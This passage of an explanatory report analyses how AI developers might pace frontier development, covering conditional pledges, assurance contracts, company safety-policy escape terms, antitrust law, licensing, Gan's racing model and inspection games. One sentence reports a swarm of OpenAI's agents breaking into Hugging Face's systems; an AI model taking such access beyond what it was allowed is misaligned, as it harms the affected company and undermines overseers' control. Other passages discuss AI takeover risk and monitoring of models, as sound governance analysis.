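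The example also includes only the two companies' gains. Customers might pay higher prices with fewer competitors, and whoever controlled the only advanced AI project would have great power over everyone else. OpenAI's new principles emphasize this danger more than the Charter's promise did. Altman writes that many people should hold power over superintelligence, not a handful of companies. Stopping to help a single leader would concentrate that power further, which may be one reason the promise is missing from the list.

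Companies are more likely to accept cooperation that leaves each of them in business. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Even this cooperation made many people suspect ulterior motives, because the companies were also worried about antitrust law.

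## What is a promise to slow down if others do worth?

Companies that want to remain rivals can each promise to slow down if the others do. In a 2026 essay, Anthropic's research institute wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, as Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* Such a pledge keeps a company from being the only one to slow down. But it doesn't slow anyone down until enough rivals accept the condition, so its value depends on how many must accept and what happens if one refuses.

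### Three signatures or six

Suppose there are six developers. Each one that holds back loses 2.5 and gives each of the six, itself included, a benefit of 1. A developer that holds back alone ends up with 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so none will. If all six hold back, each gets 6 − 2.5 = 3.5.

Barrett's work on self-enforcing treaties suggests how many developers would join a voluntary agreement. In a simple version, the members decide together whether to hold back, and outsiders do as they like. If three members hold back, they get 0.5 each. If one of them left, the other two would lose 0.5 each by continuing to hold back, so they would stop and everyone would get nothing. No member therefore wants to leave. But a fourth developer gets 3 by staying outside and only 1.5 by joining, so three developers hold back and the other three free-ride.

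Now suppose the agreement binds nobody until all six developers have signed. If the other five sign, the last developer gets 3.5 by signing and nothing by refusing. No developer can free-ride, because the agreement needs every signature. Signing is also safe, because a developer that signs has no obligations until the other five have signed too.

Economists call this an assurance contract. A developer that expects someone else to refuse has no reason to sign one, since it gets nothing either way. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a remedy called the dominant assurance contract. If the contract fails, a sponsor pays a bonus to everyone who signed. With a bonus of 0.1, a developer gains by signing no matter what it expects the others to do. If all six sign, the sponsor pays nothing.

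The all-six rule also lets a single developer defeat the agreement. Suppose one of them values each party's restraint at only 0.4. Universal restraint is then worth 2.4 to it, less than the 2.5 it loses by slowing down, so it refuses and the other five get nothing. A lower threshold would let the other five slow down without it. The table shows what the original six developers get if exactly the required number sign.

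| Signatures required | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 14 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | – | 21 |

If each of six developers has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing on any terms, an agreement that needs all six signatures has a 53 percent chance of taking effect. Requiring only five raises this to 89 percent, provided that none of the others holds out. But one might, because a lone outsider gets twice as much as a signatory.

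The all-six rule also works only if the signatories can't waive it. Once five developers have signed and the sixth has refused, the five would each get 2.5 by waiving the rule and holding back. A developer that expects them to do this will refuse, because it would then get 5 instead of 3.5. A threshold of three doesn't have this problem, because two developers would lose by holding back without a third, but the parties would have reached three without any rule.

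The threat to abandon the agreement is more believable if a single reckless developer can cause a catastrophe for everyone. Restraint by the other five then achieves little without the sixth, so they would have no reason to continue it. But then they also can't solve the problem by leaving the sixth out.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested how groups behave when they must act together to avoid a loss. Each of ten players could buy up to 20 chips, the first ten for €0.10 each and the rest for €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Players could first propose a group target and pledge a contribution, but neither was binding.

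A group can reach the target of 150 if each player buys 15 chips, which costs €6 per player. If the others each buy 15, a player who buys one chip fewer saves €1 and loses €15. The fear of loss turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, and most groups reached the target. Results changed little when players knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20.

Cooperation collapsed when the players knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. In that range, each extra chip reduces the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Every chip also pays each player €0.05, so a player who buys a chip for €1 gets back only €0.20. The ten players together get €2, so the group should buy all 200 chips, but each player would rather leave that to the others. Players still pledged to contribute, but then gave much less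 than they had pledged.

Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of this range in a second experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014). Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide. By the same arithmetic, the change should come at a width of about 16 chips. If the range is *W* chips wide, an extra chip is worth 15/*W* + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which exceeds €1 only if *W* is below about 16. For a threshold of 150, this means the players have to know it to within about 5 percent either way.

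Nobody can locate the dangerous level of AI capability that precisely. The experiments suggest that developers could agree a catastrophe would be terrible, and even announce a common goal, but still not slow down enough to avoid one. Better evidence about when a catastrophe becomes likely might help more than better evidence about how bad it would be.

The comparison with AI is limited because the players made a single decision and could not respond to one another's purchases. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other, and they can sustain pacing even when the danger rises gradually. Developers that can watch each other might therefore do better than these groups did.

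### A test that triggers a pause

Developers could replace the unknown threshold with one they can observe, such as a failed safety test. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed this in 2023 and called it "coordinated pausing". In Felstead's description, evaluators test new models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models. The developers investigate the capability and find ways to make it safer, and they resume once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

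Gan's payoffs show why a developer might prefer this to pausing alone. A developer that finds a dangerous capability gets 0.6 if it stops while its rivals continue. If it keeps quiet, everyone races and it gets 1.0. If its report makes everyone stop, it gets 2.5, so it has a reason to report. Its rivals would still be tempted to continue in secret.

An agreed test only partly solves the problem in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. A group that falls just short of a real threshold suffers the whole loss, but a developer that goes slightly past an agreed one may suffer nothing unless the parties penalize it themselves. The parties would also have to agree on which models count as similar, and a developer might design its tests so that its own models pass.

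The best-known call for a pause that year had no such condition. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, asked all developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no company paused. Felstead thinks none did because none could be confident that the others would follow.

### Escape terms in company safety policies

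The leading companies have also published policies that tie the safeguards they will use to the capabilities of their models. These policies imply a promise to slow down, because a company whose safeguards aren't ready should have to wait. Several versions, however, allow a company to relax its limits if its rivals are less careful.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, it replaced this policy with one that separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The new version dropped the general commitment to stop training whenever safeguards fell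 behind, but Anthropic still promised to delay development if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

In April 2025, OpenAI added an escape term to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

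These terms make the policies conditional pledges, and each company decides when the condition has failed. OpenAI's term is the easiest for outsiders to check, because it refers to a rival's release and requires a public announcement. Anthropic's 2024 term could apply before a rival had finished its model, so a mistaken estimate of the rival's progress might have triggered it.

If every developer used such a term, the least careful one could set the standard for all of them. For example, if three developers' safeguards were rated 9, 8 and 3 on some scale, the first two could both drop to just above 3 and still say that they were more protective than the third. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

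### What the chief executives endorsed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei proposed three steps but committed Anthropic unilaterally only to the first, which was to give outside evaluators continuing access much like that of its employees. In the second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law was an obstacle. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach an arrangement with authoritarian ones.

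Amodei wrote that pacing means companies take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. It does not mean halting technical progress or the training of models. In 2023, he thought a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little about the dangers from models that weak. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Three rivals responded within hours. The quotations below come from *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), and Altman's commitment comes from The Business Times (2026), in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

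| Who | What he wrote | What he committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Independent evaluators with employee-like access |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX (which owns xAI) | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "the direction is correct", but "the details need working through" | Nothing specific |

Altman endorsed the goal and adopted the first step, Musk endorsed the essay in general, and Hassabis endorsed its direction. None of them named a speed, a date or a list of companies whose agreement would commit his own company to slowing down. Berkowitz accurately describes the four companies as having endorsed a slower pace of development, but that is still far from an agreement that would take effect once the last company signed.

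David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that refusing would show they were trying to capture their regulators or influence the coming election. This test can't distinguish sincere companies from insincere ones, because a company that sincerely wants a joint slowdown would also refuse to slow down alone. In the six-party example, a developer that holds back alone loses 1.5, even though it would gain 3.5 from a joint agreement.

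A company can still slow down alone when something goes wrong. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused its own training, according to Axios. The pause shows a leading developer can stop for a while, but stopping after an accident doesn't require it to trust its rivals.

China is the most obvious missing signatory. Amodei accepted that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, since beyond that the Chinese projects would pull ahead. The pledge therefore depends on companies that have not been asked to sign it, and it would end early if those companies caught up faster than expected.

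### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. But a few kinds are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

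A company could reply that the agreement protects the public, but the Supreme Court has rejected a similar defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that such competition would lead to dangerous work. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from them. Few company lawyers would want to rely on that, because a company that lost could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

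The legal risk rises with the features that would make a pledge believable. The table below gives Felstead's assessment of different versions of coordinated pausing, along with each version's likely effect on a race.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Effect on a race |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Weak, because rivals can continue |
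| Each developer has a separate contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | Intermediate, because one firm's failed test still restricts the others | Stronger, if the auditor can detect violations |
| The developers sign a pausing agreement with each other | High, and possibly illegal per se | Strong on paper |
| A law requires every developer to stop at a given threshold | Very low, because the firms are obeying the law | Strong within that country |

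A written agreement with inspections and penalties would make each company more confident that the others would comply, but prosecutors could use it as evidence against them. A court would also be unlikely to enforce an illegal contract, so companies could be punished for keeping the agreement and would probably face no penalty for breaking it.

Other forms of cooperation carry less legal risk. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint safety tests, reports of accidents and near misses, shared safety methods, pooled computing power for safety work and common technical standards. These can still create legal problems if companies exchange commercially sensitive information. Six large companies already exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Such work doesn't directly slow anyone down, but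 in Fudenberg and Koh's model faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, so legal cooperation might reduce the need for an illegal agreement.

### Exemptions and guidance

Most proposals in Congress have been narrow. In July 2026, Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill that would exempt AI developers from antitrust law when they share information about threats, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that a proposed bill would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year. An exemption for sharing information about threats would not cover an agreement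 to develop AI more slowly.

The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Judging by the headline, the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new rules, though Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that this was his personal opinion. No exemption for pacing appears to have become law.

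Official guidance might be easier to get. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a planned arrangement, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) collects the views of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another objected that antitrust agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition.

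Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably true of tests and standards. A letter from the Justice Department would protect a pause less, because it would not stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing.

The cleanest solution is a law that requires all developers to slow down, since obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Felstead thought in June 2026 that no such law was imminent, though *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has since proposed principles for legislation. But a legal requirement is not a conditional pledge, and it would not bind developers abroad.

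### Does pacing protect the companies that propose it?

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

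Companies can profit from an agreement that also makes everyone safer, so their profits don't prove that the danger is a pretext. A better test is whether they would want the same agreement if there were no danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model they would not, because with the numbers used earlier and no hazard, racing is worth 0.50 to each firm and pacing only 0.40.

That reply depends on Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions that a firm gains more from its own progress than it loses from its rival's, and that development costs nothing. Suppose instead that a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits at a rate of 2.5, while its own raises them at a rate of 2. Without any hazard, racing is then worth about 0.29 and pacing about 0.31, so the firms would want to slow down even if AI were perfectly safe. They would want to even more if slowing down also saved them billions of dollars in computing costs.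 Companies spending heavily to match each other could well be in this position, which is a good reason for regulators to be suspicious.

The terms of an agreement can show whom it protects. A limit on the rate of progress, like the one in Amodei's second step, preserves the leader's advantage. In the earlier example with capabilities of 0.20 and 0.10, if both firms develop at speed 0.5, the gap stays at 0.10 for as long as the agreement lasts. A limit on the level of capability, set at the level of safety, would let the laggard catch up with the leader in 0.2 units of time. Both limits keep the most capable system equally safe, so a leader that wanted to answer its critics could propose the limit on level.

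## What do a common rule and a licence add to promises?

A law can bind developers that would never sign a pledge. Gan estimates how much this could matter by comparing what happens when three labs race with what happens when a common rule sets one research speed for all three.

The comparison covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of the three labs chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable, and keeps that share fixed throughout. It devotes another 5 percent to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Danger comes both from using capable systems and from training stronger ones. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers, so a slower lab is better prepared when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe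 at any lab destroys the future profits of all three.

The racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximizes their joint profits, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 6 percent.

That rule comes close to a pause, allowing only 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research. The labs still finish because their computing power doubles every six months and is about 2,900 times as large after 69 months. The rule also reflects only the labs' own interests, not the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else or what customers would lose by waiting for better AI.

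### Why the labs go too fast

Gan adds up the monthly hazards over the whole period and calculates how much the total falls if all three labs wait one more month. (A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 12 points.) Waiting a month reduces the value of the labs' expected profits by 0.25 percent, because the profits arrive later. A common rule therefore makes the labs keep waiting while each additional month removes more than 0.25 points of hazard.

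A racing lab also competes for the extra profit that goes to the market leader. With two equally advanced rivals, it has a one-in-three chance of winning that profit, and a 12-month lead would raise this to 55 percent. Losing a month to its rivals costs the lab about 2.5 percent of its expected profits, which brings the total cost of waiting to 2.75 percent.

The other cause of excess speed is the risk that each lab imposes on the others. If one lab waits a month alone, the hazard falls by only a third as much as if all three wait. The lab ignores the benefit to its rivals, so it waits only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the hazard by at least 3 × 2.75 = 8.25 points.

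The table shows what happens with both causes, each one alone, and neither. The 37-month figure follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the other results are Gan's own.

| Causes at work | Hazard a month must remove | Research share | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (racing) | 3 × 2.75 = 8.25 points | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest for the prize only | 2.75 points | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
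| Risk imposed on others only | 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 points | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule. But if the labs already took full account of the risk they impose on others, the risk would be 33 percent, and removing the contest would then account for only 39 percent of that difference. The share depends on the order because the two causes multiply each other, and it averages 65 percent across the two orders.

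If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap when it is removed first and 20 percent when it is removed second, or 44 percent on average. Imposed risk is then the larger cause. In all these cases, removing either cause alone closes at least 60 percent of the gap, so a government that could deal with only one would still achieve a lot.

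### One careful lab, more labs and open publication

Restraint by a single lab reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one lab voluntarily adopts the rule's speed, its two rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. A slight slowdown by one lab has almost no effect on the others' speed.

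Amodei believes a leading company's example can do more. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and writes that those companies then take more interest in the same practices. This probably works best for safety measures that appeal to staff or customers. Slower development is harder to spread this way, because a company that copies it lowers its own chance of winning the race.

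More competitors make the race faster. In Gan's model, two labs spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research and face a 53 percent risk. With four labs, research takes up all the computing power not reserved for safety, and the risk is 81 percent. If each new lab also adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in all of Gan's cases with up to five labs.

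Complete openness would have the same effect as the common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so the lab would have to weigh the full danger of that shared advance against its own small gain from finishing sooner. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some findings private, which would bring back the incentive to race. Foreign rivals could also use whatever the labs published.

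### Where the numbers come from

Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by a group of AI forecasters. Gan did not estimate the speed or danger of the race. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, that computing power doubles every six months and that the prize makes up half of the industry's value. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that labs choose that research share. The model can therefore show how strong the contest must be if labs race this fast, but not that they will.

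For some plausible inputs, racing labs would not settle on a research share of 50 percent, however weak or strong the contest between them. This is the case if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, or if racing carries less than about a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. In a very short takeoff, each month is so dangerous that labs benefit from getting through the period quickly, and delay loses much of its value. The model also fails to produce a 50 percent share if more than about 79 percent of the danger comes from systems already in use, because a slower lab keeps those systems in use for longer.

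These limits matter for the estimates Gan cites, which are median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for the takeoff period and surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous. A longer takeoff doesn't cause this problem. If the takeoff lasts 36 months under racing, the common rule extends it to 84 months and leaves a 4 percent risk.

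The labs in Gan's model also set their speed once and can't respond to each other. A voluntary agreement to keep the common speed fails in this model because each lab would gain by breaking it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat to race again can sustain such an agreement. The case for a binding rule is therefore stronger when labs can't detect a violation or respond to it in time.

### The White House Accord

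On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump prefers to call AI of any kind "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

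The two-page accord calls for four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
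4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord contains no penalties and leaves open whether its measures should later become law. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also preferred working with the companies to regulating them.

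The accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. Better audits might make the companies do more safety work. In the model, if every lab had to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1 percent.

The labs respond by racing faster, which cancels part of the benefit. By Gan's formulas, the risk would have dropped to about 46 percent if they had kept research at 50 percent of their computing power. Instead they raise it to 75 percent, which, together with the safety work, leaves no computing power for customers. Real companies need revenue, so the model probably exaggerates how much they would speed up. But the accord does not reduce what a company gains by getting ahead.

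Audits could also support restraint by letting rivals see each other's progress sooner. But the accord doesn't require the companies to publish the results, and its auditors report to each company's own board, so a company would learn little about its competitors from the audits.

### A licence as a bond

Even a legally binding speed limit needs enforcement, because each lab would gain by secretly exceeding it. A regulator can require developers to hold a licence to operate, and permanently revoke the licence of any developer it catches cheating. The licence then works like Tan's escrow deposits, except that the developer stands to lose its future profits instead of money it has set aside.

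The developer complies if the chance of detection times the future profit it would lose exceeds the gain from cheating. Suppose the licence earns it 10 a year, and it values each year's profit at 0.9 times the previous year's. The future profits are then worth 10 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. If the regulator has a 30 percent chance of catching a violation in the year it happens, the expected loss from cheating is 0.3 × 90 = 27. The developer would forgo a violation that earned it 20 but commit one that earned it 30.

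Detection depends on the regulator's staff and tools. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that proposed federal checks on new models before release would bind AI companies only in proportion to the capacity of CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. If a staff shortage cut the chance of detection to 10 percent, the deterrent in the example would fall from 27 to 9.

A licence deters cheating least near the end of a race. If the developer expects AI to make its current business worthless in two years, it has only 10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.81 = 17.1 of future profit to lose, and the deterrent falls to about 5. Cheating may also win a prize worth far more than the licence. If the developer has an even chance of winning a prize worth 200, cheating is worth 100 on average. The regulator can take away at most 90, so the developer would cheat even if it were certain to lose its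 licence. At that stage the regulator must be able to stop a dangerous project before it succeeds.

### What the law requires now

No current American state law requires a developer to get a licence before training an advanced model or limits the speed of development. State laws on advanced AI mainly require disclosure and, in Illinois, audits. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

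| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
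| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered. If the chance of detection is 30 percent, the expected fine is at most $300,000, which would not deter a company that hoped to win the AI market.

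The EU's rules come closer to a licence. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, and the European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. The developer would then lose its European sales but could continue its research elsewhere.

The US government has its own voluntary process for reviewing advanced models, based on an executive order of June 2, 2026. In September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies wrote to Trump asking him to publish the terms. If rivals don't know what a developer has agreed to, they can't rely on its restraint.

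### Speed limits and risk limits

In November 2026, Amodei outlined five principles for American legislation. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, have the models tested and audited, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to rule out full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, and would pace the most advanced AI development more generally. The first three principles extend the approach of existing laws and the accord. The last two would limit speed, which makes the largest difference in Gan's model. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps to follow the principles voluntarily.

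The AI Futures Project gives more detail on how such limits might work. Its simplest option is a temporary pause, during which companies could use their computing power only to serve customers. A longer-lasting rule would require them to use at least 70 percent of it for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Auditors would check the totals but wouldn't have to decide which projects were truly about safety, because companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results. A company that did capability research under the name of safety would be using its own resources to help its competitors, much as in Gan's case of complete openness.

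In Gan's model, holding every lab to a research share of 5 percent lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent, before counting any benefit from the additional safety work. The AI Futures Project expects the published safety research to advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent would. If so, the effective share would be 10 percent, and the risk in Gan's model would be 52 percent.

The drawback of a fixed share is that most of the extra time comes early, while the systems are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down later, when a mistake is more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research. One of its options would therefore let companies use an AI model for their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This slows fast progress more than slow progress, so it would cause little delay if rapid self-improvement turned out to be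 impossible.

Its preferred system limits risk directly. Each company would have to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the government would cap it, for example at 1 percent a month. Companies could meet the cap by designing safer systems and monitoring them more closely, as well as by slowing down.

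The AI Futures Project thinks such a system could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 75 to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. But a monthly cap doesn't guarantee this total. Three companies that each run a 1 percent risk every month have a combined risk of about 42 percent over 18 months, but about 60 percent over 30 months. A slower takeoff would need a lower monthly cap or a limit on the total.

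### Who would control the limits?

Companies would press the assessors to find their systems safe, and the AI Futures Project admits it is hard to build an institution that can resist this pressure. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Limits on computing power are cruder, but they apply to every company equally and leave less to judgement.

Licensing also gives existing companies a reason to keep newcomers out. A licence deters cheating only if it is profitable, and it is most profitable when few companies have one. In the earlier example, if new competitors reduced a holder's profit from 10 to 2 a year, the deterrent would fall from 27 to 5.4. Existing companies could therefore argue that excluding newcomers improves safety, and they would be partly right. This gives some substance to the Trump administration's complaint, reported by Law360, that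 AI companies seeking an antitrust exemption were trying to shut out competitors. A regulator could avoid the problem by requiring a cash deposit, which deters cheating even when there are many competitors.

Foreign developers limit what any national rule can achieve. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods. If the common rule in Gan's model can delay the labs by no more than 12 months, it can reduce the risk from 75 percent to 47 percent at best, compared with 6 percent when there is no deadline. A domestic rule could even increase the danger worldwide if it held back careful developers while reckless ones abroad caught up.

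The AI Futures Project still favours starting with domestic rules in the United States. China might adopt similar rules for its own safety, and the United States could speed up again if it were about to lose its lead. American companies could also use the slowdown to protect their models from theft. Without that protection, a faster race might give China stronger systems.

An agreement with China would relax the 12-month limit, but the US government has given mixed signals about one. Amodei notes that the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety around the time he announced the accord with the six companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

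## How much inspection deters cheating?

Whether a national regulator or a treaty sets a speed limit for AI developers, someone has to check that they keep to it. Inspections cost money and can reveal secrets, so governments will want to know how few are enough. The same question came up in the early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) reports that the United States demanded seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three.

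In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) worked out how an inspector should spread a fixed number of visits over a series of events, such as earth tremors that might be nuclear explosions. Game theorists call such models inspection games and now also apply them to tax audits, fare evasion and pollution.

### How likely must detection be?

In Gan's prisoner's dilemma, a country gets 2.5 if both hold back (C), 3.2 if it alone advances (T), 1.0 if both race (R) and 0.6 if it alone holds back (S). Suppose country A holds back and country B secretly advances. If A finds out in time, it will race too, and B's payoff will fall from 3.2 to 1.0.

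If A detects cheating with probability *q*, B gets T − *q*(T − R) on average by cheating, or 3.2 − 2.2*q*. It gets 2.5 by complying. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if *q* is at least

(T − C)/(T − R) = 0.7/2.2 ≈ 0.32.

The threshold is this low because B gains only 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. A more valuable breakout would raise it, so if T were 5 instead of 3.2, A would need a 63 percent chance of detection. Detection counts only if it leaves A enough time to respond, and detecting a breakout that early becomes harder as computing power grows.

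Deterring B is easier than stopping it. As Gan points out, a breakout attempted at the threshold would still succeed 68 percent of the time. If A worries that B might miscalculate or value winning more than the model assumes, A will want a much higher *q*. To keep the chance of missing a breakout below 10 percent, A needs a *q* above 90 percent.

Weak inspection can also tempt an honest country to cheat. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) notes that a country that expects its rival to get away with cheating has more reason to break the agreement first. Baker's review of nuclear treaties gives some grounds for optimism, since the strongest inspection systems have no known major failures. But weaker ones repeatedly missed secret nuclear facilities, and nobody can count the violations that went undetected.

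### Why inspectors choose at random

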